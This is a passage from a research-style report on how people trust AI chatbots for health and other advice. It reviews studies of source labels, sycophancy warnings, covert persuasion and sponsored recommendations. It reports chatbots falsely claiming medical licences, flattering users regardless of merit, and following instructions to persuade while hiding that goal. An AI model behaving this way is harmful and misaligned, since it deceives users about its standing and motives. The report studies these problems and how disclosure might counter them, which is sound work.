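Wadhwa and colleagues believe that the formal wording interrupted the workers' routine and made them compare the advice with what they already knew. One worker said she had known the right answer and spotted the mistake because the official style made her slow down. The friendly version seems to have had the opposite effect. Another worker was confused to read that a child who misses the measles and rubella vaccine at nine months should not have it later, a rule she had never heard of. But the chatbot added that another ASHA had given the same advice, so she accepted it and assumed it was a recent update.

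The workers' training may matter as much as the formal tone. They had studied the government's guidelines, so they were well placed to notice when a chatbot misreported them. They could not contradict a story about what Radhika had done, because their training didn't cover it. The study can't separate these explanations, since the health department's chatbot differed from the others in its name, picture and tone as well as in the source it cited.

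If the health workers' training explains this result, patients might respond differently to an official label. Most patients don't know what the health department recommends, so they couldn't check the answer against it. An emblem on a wrong answer might make them more likely to follow it. Wadhwa and colleagues tested only health workers and note that their results might not apply to other groups.

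The health department's voice helped the workers most but was the least popular. When the workers chose between pairs of chatbots, they picked the fellow worker's stories in 53 of 61 comparisons and picked the health department 11 times. Across both kinds of question, they would have followed 34 of the 36 wrong answers that came as a fellow worker's story. A developer who trained a chatbot on such preferences would therefore reward the voice that made mistakes hardest to catch.

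The workers had understandable reasons for liking that voice. They often turn to each other for help, partly because supervisors are far away and sometimes scold them, and because a colleague usually knows what local families will accept. The researchers argue that the danger arises when a chatbot gains a colleague's credibility without being accountable as a colleague would be. They suggest combining the two voices, so that an answer describes what a local worker did and then cites the guideline, but they have not tested this.

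These results are based on what workers said they would do after reading a single mock-up. In a real conversation, they could have asked a follow-up question, and they might have learned over time which kinds of answer to doubt. A real chatbot would also be wrong less than half the time, so users would have less reason to stay alert.

### Chatbots that claim to be doctors

The health department had not endorsed any of the answers in that experiment, and the researchers told the workers this afterwards. Members of the public might not be told when a chatbot falsely claims medical standing. On 1 May 2026, Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine sued Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, a service where users create character chatbots and talk to those made by others.

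According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), a state investigator searched the site for "psychiatry" and chose a character called Emilie, described as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." When he said he had been feeling sad, empty and tired, the chatbot mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. He asked whether it could assess him for medication, and it replied, "Well technically, I could. It's within my remit as a Doctor." It claimed to have studied medicine at Imperial College London and to be licensed in the United Kingdom. When he asked about Pennsylvania, it claimed to be licensed there too and gave a licence number that the state says is invalid.

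Pennsylvania alleges that this was the unlicensed practice of medicine and is asking for a preliminary injunction to stop the company's chatbots from posing as licensed professionals. Under the state's Medical Practice Act, a court can stop unlicensed practice without proof that it injured anyone. So the complaint cites about 45,500 interactions with Emilie by mid-April 2026, but doesn't show how many users believed they were talking to a psychiatrist or acted on what they read.

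Character.AI declined to discuss the case, but its spokesperson told Engadget that the characters are fictional and that prominent notices in every chat tell users to treat everything a character says as fiction (*Pennsylvania is suing Character.AI over chatbots that pretend to be licensed doctors*). According to the lawyers' note in Mondaq, *Pennsylvania Sues Character.ai Over Chatbot That Posed As Licensed Psychiatrist*, part of the company's argument is that users who have read these notices cannot reasonably claim to have relied on the information.

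Users of such a character therefore get contradictory statements about its source from the company and the chatbot. They may not always believe the company, since in Pataranutaporn's study fewer than half of the people told that their chatbot was malicious still believed this after talking to it. But a notice that a character is fictional is easier to believe than a claim that it is malicious, and many people open Character.AI because they want fiction.

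Emilie probably made its false claim because the description set up a scene between a psychiatrist and a patient, and a chatbot instructed to play a psychiatrist tends to claim whatever qualifications the role requires. It would do so whether or not a real doctor was involved, so the claim is no evidence that one was. Patients can usually rely on a person's claim to be a doctor, partly because anyone who makes that claim falsely risks prosecution.

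Gretchen Chapman, who studies decision-making at Carnegie Mellon University, says in ICT&health's *The psychology of trust in health chatbots* (2026) that people rely on credentials, titles and confident technical language because they rarely have the time or knowledge to check an expert's claims. These signs are often reliable when they come from a person, but a chatbot can easily imitate them. A licence number is a more useful sign than a title because a patient can check it with the licensing board.

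The problem extends beyond one character or company. In *As Pennsylvania Cracks Down on AI, Multiple Chatbots Continue to Pose as Doctors*, White (2026) reported that chatbots on five websites claimed to hold Pennsylvania medical licences when journalists prompted them. The report shows that such claims are easy to obtain, but it doesn't measure how often patients come across them without asking.

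*AI Chatbot's Medical Claims Highlight Enforcement Risks* (Nath, Quinn and Humphries, 2026) reported that the suit was still pending on 18 August 2026. By October Character.AI was in bankruptcy proceedings, and WGMD's *Delaware Joins States Seeking Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reported that a coalition of states wanted any sale of its assets to include safeguards for children and for private conversations.

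Some state laws now also restrict chatbots' use of professional titles (Holland & Knight, *The AI Doctor Will See You Now*, 2026). A bill that passed the New York Senate in May 2026 would prevent operators from escaping liability merely by telling users they are talking to a chatbot, and would allow penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

Landrum and colleagues found that calling an openly artificial adviser a nurse did not raise its credibility above ChatGPT's, but attributing the same advice to a licensed human did. Rules against false claims to be a licensed person therefore seem likely to prevent more misplaced trust than rules against medical-sounding names for chatbots that users already know are AI.

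## Warning labels and short lessons on how chatbots behave

Knowing that an answer came from an AI system doesn't tell users how that system tends to behave. Sycophancy is hard to notice, so a company could warn users about it on the screen or teach them about it in a short lesson beforehand. Cheng and colleagues suggested this after finding that a chatbot that sided with people made them less willing to repair a conflict, and researchers have since tested the idea. The trials of warning labels concern personal conflicts and politics, not medical advice, so applying the results to health questions involves some guesswork.

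### A banner above the chat

The most direct test is *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). Its 2,610 participants had all been through a dispute like one of four scenarios, such as leaving someone out or getting involved in somebody else's business. They discussed their own dispute with a chatbot over eight turns. Everyone used the same version of GPT-4o, with hidden instructions to treat the user's behaviour as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and to stay polite and empathetic.

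The four groups differed only in the banner displayed above the chat throughout. One group saw no banner, and another saw "This chatbot is AI, not human." The third saw a sycophancy warning that the chatbot was AI and "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The fourth saw a longer version, which added that this behavior had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot, how far they had been in the right, and how willing they were to apologise, make amends or change. The table compares each group with the people who saw no banner. Differences are in standard deviations, which measure how much individual answers vary, and brackets show 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of effects reasonably compatible with the data.

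| Banner | Moral trust | Perceived objectivity | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI label only | No detectable change | No detectable change | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) |
| Sycophancy warning | −0.18 | −0.11 | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) |
| Sycophancy warning with harms | −0.16 | −0.11 | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

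The AI label made no detectable difference to any ratings. The sycophancy warning slightly lowered moral trust, which concerns qualities such as honesty. If the ratings roughly followed a bell curve, someone who saw the warning would give a lower rating than someone who saw no banner about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the warning had no effect. The warning also lowered performance trust, which concerns competence, by 0.11. Describing the harms had little further effect.

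People who saw the sycophancy warning were also less willing to use the chatbot again, by 0.15. That reluctance could be useful even if the warning has no effect during a conversation, because someone who returns less often gets less flattery. But the experiment measured only what people said they would do.

### How much help the experiment can rule out

Before collecting data, the researchers chose 0.15 as the smallest effect they would consider meaningful. They would conclude that a banner had not meaningfully reduced the chatbot's influence only if the confidence interval excluded an improvement that large.

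By this rule, the results for the sycophancy warning are inconclusive. The data are compatible with the warning having lowered people's belief that they were right by as much as 0.19, raised their willingness to repair the conflict by as much as 0.17, or had no effect. For the longer warning, the data rule out a worthwhile increase in willingness to repair the conflict, but not a worthwhile fall in people's belief that they were right. The abstract's statement that the warning "does not reliably reduce" the chatbot's influence is therefore more accurate than the paper's title.

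The difference between perception and influence is also less clear than the paper's title implies. The sycophancy warning changed perceived objectivity by 0.11, which was statistically significant, and belief in being right by 0.08, which was not, but the two effects are almost the same size.

Because every participant talked to a sycophantic chatbot, we can't tell from the experiment what share of the chatbot's influence the warning removed. If, hypothetically, the chatbot had raised people's belief that they were right by 0.4, the warning might have undone nearly half of that increase or none of it.

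Another experiment suggests that warnings have little influence. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, Marvel and Ju's *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models* (2026) found that warning labels did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic AI causes in political discussions.

### Why the chatbot's verdict may survive a warning

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a warning affects how people evaluate a chatbot when they stop to think about it, while flattery works by making them feel understood and cared for. The results fit this explanation, since neither sycophancy warning made people feel significantly less understood. The researchers also cite earlier work in which flattery influenced people's behaviour even after they recognised it as insincere.

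People may also accept that chatbots flatter users in general but doubt that it is happening to them. A banner that only mentions what a chatbot "may" do makes it easy to keep that doubt.

The researchers' third suggestion, which has less support, is that a warning gives people a false sense of understanding the chatbot, which makes them rely on it more. They cite two studies for this. The experiment about an invented city's flood barrier did not test a warning. In the other experiment, a lesson about ChatGPT made Estonian students reject more of its correct advice, which is closer to the opposite effect.

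A chatbot's omissions may matter too. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person in a dispute or consider that person's point of view. A user who has read a warning can discount the chatbot's approval but still hasn't heard the other side. The chatbot's arguments may also still seem convincing after the user stops trusting it. And a fixed banner doesn't show which replies to doubt, unlike the annotations of manipulative messages in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026).

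### Labels that only identify a chatbot as AI

Regulators have favoured the label that had the least effect in this experiment, the one telling users that they are interacting with an AI system. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires chatbot providers to make sure users know this. Ibrahim and colleagues describe such disclosure as the focus of recent legislative proposals on social uses of AI. They cite measures including California's SB 243, on companion chatbots, and New York's S9051B, which would prohibit AI companions from using features considered unsafe for minors.

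A test of the European approach gave the same result. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults discuss one of 60 policy issues with a chatbot based on a GPT-5.6 model. The chatbot was instructed to argue for a policy using facts and evidence, and to hide that it was trying to persuade. Participants knew that a campaign promoting the policy was behind the conversation.

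The conversation raised support for the policy by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label, and by 13.1 points with a prominent "AI-generated" label before and during the chat. The researchers could rule out a label effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction, which is much better evidence of little or no effect than a nonsignificant difference alone.

Of the participants who saw the label, 97.8% remembered it, but nearly all of them already knew they were talking to a chatbot. In every group, including the one without a label, 98–99% of participants correctly said that they had talked to an AI chatbot. An identity label might still help someone who would otherwise mistake a chatbot for a person, but the experiment included hardly any such people.

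### Warnings about persuasion

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a third group the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and the order to conceal its goal. Support for the policy rose by only 6.3 points in this group, about half as much as in the other groups. These participants argued back more, found the conversation more manipulative and felt less warmly towards the chatbot. They also judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it. The experiment can't show which part of the disclosure mattered most, and learning that the chatbot had orders to hide its goal may have been enough to make people wary.

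A more general warning may also work. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Participants discussed either housing policy with GPT-4.1 or one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The chatbot always argued against the participant's existing view, except with people near the middle of the scale.

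Before the conversation, some participants read that language models can have "motives beyond just providing accurate information", that people can instruct them to persuade, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue. In the second experiment, some participants also learned which position their chatbot would argue for. In the pooled results, warnings reduced the change in people's opinions by 48%. Knowing the chatbot's position made no significant difference beyond the general warning.

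The warnings clearly helped people resist the chatbot, but the size of the effect is less certain than the 48% figure and its confidence interval of 37% to 60% suggest. Without a warning, opinions moved by a pooled average of 8.4 points on a 100-point scale. When the researchers pooled the warnings' effects in points instead of percentages, the reduction was 2.1 points, which is a quarter of 8.4 rather than about half. The two calculations probably weight the topics differently, and conversations on some topics were much more persuasive than on others.

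Trust in generative AI fell by less than one point out of 100, which was not statistically significant. So this warning changed how far people were persuaded without clearly changing their trust. The sycophancy warning lowered trust, but people's judgement of their dispute did not clearly change. Orchinik and Rand measured trust in generative AI in general, while Ibrahim and colleagues measured trust in the chatbot people had just used. But a researcher who recorded only trust would have drawn the wrong conclusion about influence from either experiment.

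Neither persuasion experiment shows that the people who resisted were better off, because some of the chatbots' arguments may have been good. Orchinik and Rand suggest testing whether their warning also makes people resist beneficial persuasion. This matters for health advice because a chatbot might be urging someone to take a medicine they need.

### Why the persuasion warnings did better

Part of the disagreement comes from how the researchers measured influence. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, a reduction of 6.8 points equaled 0.25 standard deviations. If opinions varied about as much in Orchinik and Rand's experiments, their 2.1-point effect would be about 0.08 standard deviations, the same as the sycophancy warning's effect on people's belief that they were right. Orchinik and Rand could detect an effect this small because they recorded each person's opinion before and after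 the conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues asked people only afterwards how right they had been, so differences among people and among their disputes could hide a small effect.

This doesn't explain why disclosing the chatbot's instructions worked so well. The disclosure had an effect of 0.25, while the data for the sycophancy warning are compatible with an effect of at most 0.19 on people's belief that they were right. The difference may be due to wording, because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr told people what their chatbot had been instructed to do, whereas the sycophancy banner mentioned only what the chatbot might do. The banner understated the bias, since that chatbot had instructions to take the user's side every time. An experiment could add a banner disclosing those instructions and test whether people discounted the chatbot's support more.

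People may also find it easier to resist a chatbot that contradicts them than one that flatters them, because they can dismiss its arguments without questioning their own opinion. This explanation is plausible for Orchinik and Rand's experiments, in which the chatbot usually took the opposing side. It fits the UK experiment less well, because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no evidence that the disclosure's effect depended on whether people already supported the policy.

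If the specific wording does matter, this approach will be hard to apply to ordinary sycophancy. Models learn that tendency in training, so a company has no written text to quote, as it would for an instructed objective. It could truthfully say little more in a banner than that the chatbot sometimes agrees with people who are wrong, unless it also published how often this happens.

It isn't clear which experiments apply better to medical advice. A person hoping to hear that a lump is harmless resembles the participants with a personal conflict, because they welcome the chatbot's reassurance. A person whose chatbot argues against a vaccine they had planned to get is more like the participants in the persuasion experiments.

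### Lessons on how chatbots work

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) tested a short lesson with 36 Estonian students in their last year of high school. Half spent about four minutes reading a text that explained that ChatGPT is a statistical model trained to predict the next piece of text, showed examples of its mistakes and gave tips on using it. The others read only a short general introduction.

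The students then worked on eight maths puzzles designed for younger pupils. Each puzzle came with a screenshot of GPT-4o's solution, and half the solutions were wrong. The students could accept the solution or solve the puzzle themselves.

| Text the students read | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| General introduction | 80.9% | 55.9% |
| Lesson on how ChatGPT works | 63.2% | 48.7% |

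The lesson reduced the acceptance of correct solutions by about 18 points, which was statistically significant. It also reduced the acceptance of wrong solutions by about seven points, but this was not significant. Students who read the lesson were therefore more sceptical but no better at telling good advice from bad. With so few students, the true effects could be quite different.

The design may also exaggerate the harm of scepticism. Students who rejected a solution had to choose from four options that left out ChatGPT's answer, so anyone who rejected a correct solution was bound to get the puzzle wrong. At home, solving the puzzle independently would be a good way to check ChatGPT's answer.

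After the lesson, students felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not significantly better informed about its limitations, perhaps because they already knew them. Knowing that a model predicts text doesn't help anyone find the mistake in a worked solution. Students who spent longer on the wrong solutions were less likely to accept them, but the lesson did not make students spend longer.

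In a study by Peters and Scharlau, people classified images with advice from an AI system that became less accurate during the experiment. Urging them to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it, according to TRR 318, the German research project behind the study.

Other lessons have done better, so the Estonian result doesn't show that lessons in general fail. Puppart and Aru cite a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance on an AI system. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that an AI literacy lesson improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task.

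### Machine, tool or companion

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, tested whether it matters how a lesson describes language models. They made three videos, each under five minutes. One explained how a model produces text, another described the tasks it is useful for, and the third presented it as a possible companion with its own intentions. A control group watched no video.

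In the first experiment, with 470 people, the companion video led viewers to credit language models with more mental capacities, such as having intentions. It did not increase their trust in the models' answers, which averaged 4.31 out of 7, compared with 4.77 after the tool video.

A second experiment measured how much 604 people relied on a fictitious AI system called Theta. With Theta's help, they answered eight difficult factual questions, such as whether it is possible to scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves, for example by claiming that diving was possible and then that it was completely banned.

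People gave the same answer as Theta 74–77% of the time, with no significant difference between the video groups. But those who had watched the machine video reacted more strongly to contradictions. They followed 87% of Theta's consistent answers and 57% of its self-contradictory ones, compared with 85% and 62% across all participants.

This result is encouraging because contradictions are a good reason for doubt in everyday use. But doubting Theta's self-contradictory answers couldn't make people more accurate in the experiment, since those answers were right as often as its consistent ones. The video also didn't protect people from answers that were wrong but consistent, and a chatbot that confidently supports a user's mistake may never contradict itself.

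### A lesson on which health questions to ask

Only one of the lessons covered here was about health, and it taught people to think about their questions before asking them. Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT*, a trial with Australian adults who had used ChatGPT but had not been to university. They analysed answers from 592 people, who saw a short animation, a set of images or neither.

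Participants rated how likely they were to ask ChatGPT about health scenarios. For higher-risk scenarios, where an answer would normally require a clinician's interpretation, the control group averaged 3.12 out of 5, compared with 2.69 after seeing the images and 2.42 after seeing the animation. Neither lesson changed people's intention to ask lower-risk questions.

The lessons also increased people's knowledge of ChatGPT and lowered their trust in its responses, according to the trial's preprint. People still remained just as willing to ask it lower-risk health questions. This response was more selective than that of the Estonian students, who rejected good advice along with bad. But the trial did not test whether people could recognise a wrong answer, which is a different skill from choosing suitable questions.

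Some participants may also have stated the intentions they thought the researchers wanted to hear, since the survey was about the lesson's subject. Avoiding ChatGPT helps only if people then ask someone better qualified, and a person who can't get an appointment might get no advice at all.

### Asking a question instead of stating a view

Warnings and lessons are meant to change how a person reads a chatbot's answer. Users can also change the answer itself, even if they know nothing about how the chatbot learned to agree with them.

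*Ask don't tell*, a UK AI Security Institute (AISI) study by Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, tested how much the form of a message affects a chatbot's reply. The researchers wrote yes/no questions about hobbies, social relationships, mental health and medical topics, then turned each into statements with the same content. Some statements were plain, some began with a phrase such as "I believe", and some expressed strong conviction. They sent the questions and statements to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had other language models score the replies for sycophancy.

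AISI reported that the questions produced almost no sycophancy, while the statements scored 24 percentage points higher on the graders' scale. Sycophancy increased with the user's certainty and was higher for "I believe" than for "the user believes". Replies on medical and mental-health topics were less sycophantic than those on hobbies and relationships, but the wording still made a difference.

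Some of this gap is unavoidable because a neutral question contains no opinion for the model to agree with, which is also why the method is useful. Someone who writes "I'm convinced this rash is eczema" could instead ask "Is this rash eczema?" and describe the rash in the same way. That question still names a suspected cause, and the study did not compare such questions with open ones like "What could this rash be?"

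Developers could have a model rewrite users' statements as questions before answering them. In the study, this reduced sycophancy more than instructing the model not to be sycophantic, and it worked best when one model rewrote the statement and another answered it.

The study used single, artificial messages on matters without a clear correct answer, so it doesn't show that questions produce more accurate medical advice. It also had no human readers. A less agreeable answer might not change the mind of someone already convinced, and a long conversation gives users many other chances to reveal their views to the chatbot.

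A banner could tell people to ask a question instead of stating their view. None of the label trials tested this advice, but it would give users something to do while they were writing, whereas the sycophancy warning left them to work out how much of the answer to believe.

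## Sponsored recommendations and the disclosure of commercial interests

A company can disclose advertising much more precisely than sycophancy, because it knows which businesses have paid and what they sell. Search engines and online shops already label paid listings "Sponsored". People can skip those listings because they are separate, but a chatbot can argue for a product in the middle of its advice.

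### Choosing an e-book with a chatbot's help

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to each choose one from a catalogue of 5,495. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. Some used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to a chatbot based on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

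The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the displayed books to be "sponsored". Each time a chatbot searched the catalogue, for example, it received the five closest matches, one of them sponsored. Someone who ignored the promotion would therefore pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. The table shows what people did in the five versions of the task.

| Version | Treatment of sponsored books | People who chose one | Detection score |
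|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | Listed first, without a label | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat placement | Shown first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Persuasion | Chatbot told to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuasion with disclosure | The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Hidden persuasion | Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

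Moving from search to chat did not by itself significantly change the share of participants who chose a sponsored book. Instructing the model to persuade raised that share by 34 percentage points over chat placement. The five models did not differ significantly. Chat placement is a fairer baseline than search, because the search page had no sales pitch and its rate was barely above chance. Salvi and colleagues emphasise the comparison with search, in which persuasion nearly tripled the rate.

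The chatbots rarely lied. They praised sponsored books, linked them to the person's stated tastes and wrote 67 more words about them on average. They also added caveats about the other books or described them flatly, and these two habits had the strongest association with choosing a sponsored book. The association doesn't prove that they caused the choice, because the chatbots decided how to argue in each conversation. But it suggests that someone who checked every claim about the recommended book could still miss the bias, which lay partly in how little the chatbot had written about the alternatives.

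### What the detection score measures

After choosing a book, participants said whether they had perceived any bias or promotional steering. Those who had also said which products they thought the system had favoured. A person's detection score is the share of those products that were sponsored, and anyone who reported no bias scores zero.

Suppose ten people use the chatbot, and seven report no bias and score zero. Of the other three, one names two sponsored books and scores 100%, one names a sponsored book and an unsponsored one and scores 50%, and one names only an unsponsored book and scores zero. The group's average is 15%, although three of the ten people suspected bias.

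In the persuasion group, 22.3% of people reported bias, and on average 80.1% of the books they said the chatbot was promoting were sponsored. Multiplying these figures gives the score of 17.9%.

Some people suspect bias without correctly identifying the sponsored products. In the search group, only 24.4% of the products people named were sponsored, close to what guessing would produce. Dividing that group's score by this figure suggests that about 12% of people reported bias. With hidden persuasion, the share was only slightly higher, at 14.6%, but 68.0% of the products those people named were sponsored. A researcher who asked only whether the chatbot seemed biased would have missed this difference.

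The disclosure group's score of 35.1% is harder to interpret, because someone who saw the labels and thought the promotion was open and fair could report no bias and score zero. So the score doesn't mean that only a third of people saw the labels. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed the labels but didn't connect them to the way the chatbot argued.

### How much the label could have helped

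The share of people choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with the warning and labels, but the difference was not statistically significant. With about 400 people in each group, the researchers had planned to detect differences of about 10 points. Their published standard errors imply a 95% confidence interval from a reduction of about 12 points to an increase of about 1 point.

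If the labels had no effect, a single comparison would show a difference this large about 10% of the time. But the researchers compared all five versions with one another, making ten comparisons, and each additional comparison raises the odds of finding a large difference by chance. After they corrected for this, the figure rose to 47%.

The disclosure may therefore have removed anywhere from none to a third of the chatbot's influence. Even if it removed a third, nearly half of the people who saw the labels would still have chosen a sponsored book. The researchers are right that labels are not enough, but we can't conclude that labels do nothing.

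The comparison has another weakness. The persuasion group took part in January 2026 and the disclosure group from 9 to 11 February, so the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two groups at the same time. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT on 9 February, and the news might have made the disclosure group more suspicious of chatbots that sell things. If so, the labels themselves had even less effect than the comparison suggests.

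Disclosure worked better in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment on policy issues, where showing participants the chatbot's instructions cut its persuasive effect by about half. The e-book shoppers learned which books the chatbot would promote, but not that it would also make the other books sound worse, so they had little reason to reconsider them.

Telling the chatbots to hide their intent reduced sponsored choices by 20.5 points, far more than disclosure did. To avoid notice, they wrote fuller descriptions of the unsponsored books and made fewer personal appeals. A sponsor would lose some sales this way but be about half as likely to be caught, a trade some businesses might accept.

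### Second thoughts after the debriefing

Participants could keep their book or take $1 instead. Between 30.3% and 38.7% of each group kept the book, with no significant differences between groups. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the chatbots had genuinely convinced participants, since people who had merely given in to a sales pitch should have readily taken the money.

The test is weaker than it sounds. Roughly two-thirds of people in every group preferred a dollar to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40, so few of them can have wanted the book they chose very much. The sponsored books were picked at random from the same close matches as the others, so a person steered towards one probably lost little.

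The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored, explained the purpose of the study and offered the choice again. The share keeping their book barely changed in the search group, but fell by 3.2 points in the chat placement group and by about five points in each persuasion group. Since only about 35% had kept their book at first, a five-point fall means roughly one in seven of them changed their minds.

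After the debriefing, people who had seen the warning and labels changed their minds as often as those who had not. If they had already learned everything that mattered from the labels, the debriefing should have made less difference to them. Either they learned something new from it about how the chatbot had behaved, or they disliked hearing that they had been in a study of manipulation.

### When human advisers disclose a conflict of interest

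Doctors and financial advisers have disclosed payments for much longer than chatbots have, and research on human advisers shows that disclosure can leave people worse off. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of coins in a jar. The estimators saw the jar only briefly and relied on advisers who had examined it closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate, and others if it was high.

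When the second kind of adviser had to disclose this incentive, they recommended higher values than when they could keep it secret. The estimators discounted the advice, but not by enough, and were less accurate than they would have been without the disclosure. For example, suppose a jar is worth $15 (the other figures here are invented). An adviser with a secret incentive suggests $18, and the estimator settles on $17. After disclosing the incentive, the adviser suggests $23. The estimator takes off $4 instead of $1, but still settles on $19.

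The researchers gave two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. An adviser who expects the listener to discount the advice can exaggerate to compensate. An adviser may also feel that a listener who has been warned is responsible for the outcome, which makes biased advice easier to justify, an effect psychologists call moral licensing.

Disclosure can also put pressure on the listener. Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found in *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013) that people trusted advice less after the adviser disclosed a conflict of interest, yet felt more pressure to follow it. Rejecting the advice would have implied that the adviser was dishonest and cost the adviser a payment that both now knew about. The pressure eased when the disclosure came from someone else, or when people could decide in private or change their minds later.

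Later studies were more encouraging about advisers. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest. Advisers who would have to disclose a conflict tended to avoid having one, and so had no reason to give biased advice. Sah also found that disclosure can reduce bias when it reminds advisers of a professional duty to put clients first. The effects on patients seem to be small. In a field experiment at the Cleveland Clinic, patients who received letters about their doctors' payments from industry knew more about the payments, but researchers detected no drop in trust in their doctors or increase in missed appointments.

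### Which of these effects a chatbot could have

A chatbot could exaggerate after a disclosure without feeling entitled to mislead anyone. If a company trained it to sell labelled products, and exaggerating won back sales lost to customers' caution, training would reward exaggeration. The e-book chatbots had no such training, and they argued in nearly the same way with and without the labels, except that they sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. Customers could then read the label as a recommendation instead of a warning.

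Moral licensing is a more realistic concern for the company, because people there decide what the chatbot's instructions allow. Managers who have labeled a product "Sponsored" might feel freer to let the chatbot push it. The e-book experiment couldn't show this, since the researchers wrote the instructions and kept them the same.

The pressure to comply should be weaker with a chatbot. It loses nothing when someone turns down its advice, and users normally decide in private, after seeing a label that is part of the interface and not the conversation. People felt less pressure from human advisers under these conditions. Refusing might still feel rude after half an hour of warm, attentive conversation with a chatbot, but the labels in the e-book experiment did not increase sponsored choices.

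The difficulty of knowing how much to discount advice applies fully to sponsored chatbot recommendations. A shopper can't tell from the label "sponsored" whether the chatbot would have recommended the product anyway, or how far down its list the product would otherwise have been.

Sah and Loewenstein found in 2014 that advisers who had to disclose conflicts of interest were more likely to avoid them when they could. This may be the most important effect of disclosure. Companies that have to disclose paid influence on their chatbots' answers might likewise decide not to sell it, which would benefit users even if they never read a label.

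### Where the major chatbots show advertisements

As of May 2026, the large companies said they kept advertisements out of the answers. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) compares their official statements.

| Service | Advertising, according to the company |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Labelled ads below answers, for some users |
| Microsoft Copilot | Ads below answers, with a sentence explaining their connection to the conversation |
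| Google AI Overviews (summaries in search results) | Ads above, below and, in some markets, within the summary |
| Meta AI | Conversations may be used to personalise ads on Meta's other services; no paid placement in answers disclosed |
| Perplexity | Product listings that advertisers cannot pay to appear in |
| Claude | No ads, and no influence by advertisers on answers |

OpenAI gives the most detail. According to its FAQ, *Ads in ChatGPT*, adults on the Free and Go plans may see ads, while people on more expensive plans don't. Free users can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages and features. The company chooses ads based on the current conversation, advertisers' bids and, if the user allows it, past chats and ChatGPT's memory of them.

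OpenAI says that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, that they run on separate systems, and that the chatbot can't see an ad unless a user shares it. If so, the e-book result for chat placement (26.8%) is a better guide to ChatGPT's current advertising than the result for persuasion (61.2%), although even chat placement put sponsored books among the chatbot's own recommendations.

Users have no easy way to check this promise. They could compare answers from accounts with and without ads, but ChatGPT's answers vary anyway, and one person couldn't ask often enough to detect a small shift. OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" in a March update to *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), but gave no figures. Trust would hold steady if the promise were true, but also if it were false and nobody had noticed, as most of the e-book shoppers hadn't.

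### Health conversations and health advertisers

When OpenAI began testing ads in February 2026, it said they could not appear near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". The change log in its *Ad policies* (2026) shows that OpenAI narrowed this exclusion in April by ending its default block on ads in medical-advice conversations.

The 20 November version excludes ads from conversations about a sensitive health condition affecting the user, a relative or a close friend, and from conversations involving significant mental distress. OpenAI told AdExchanger (*Healthcare Ads Are Coming To ChatGPT*) that this applies even if the condition is only "strongly implied". A spokesperson said in Marketing Brew's *ChatGPT is making room for ads from regulated verticals* that conversations OpenAI considers less sensitive may include general questions about exercise or diet.

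In the United States, OpenAI may also approve health advertisers one at a time. The eligible categories include dietary supplements, medical tests, health insurance, hospitals and urgent care. One agency placing hospital ads told AdExchanger that it targets questions such as "I'm looking to understand heart health".

This boundary depends on what users reveal. Someone who mentions their own angina should see no ads, while someone who has angina but only asks how to keep a heart healthy might see an ad for a hospital. People who leave personal details out of their questions, whether for privacy or to avoid a sycophantic answer, could make a personal worry look like general curiosity.

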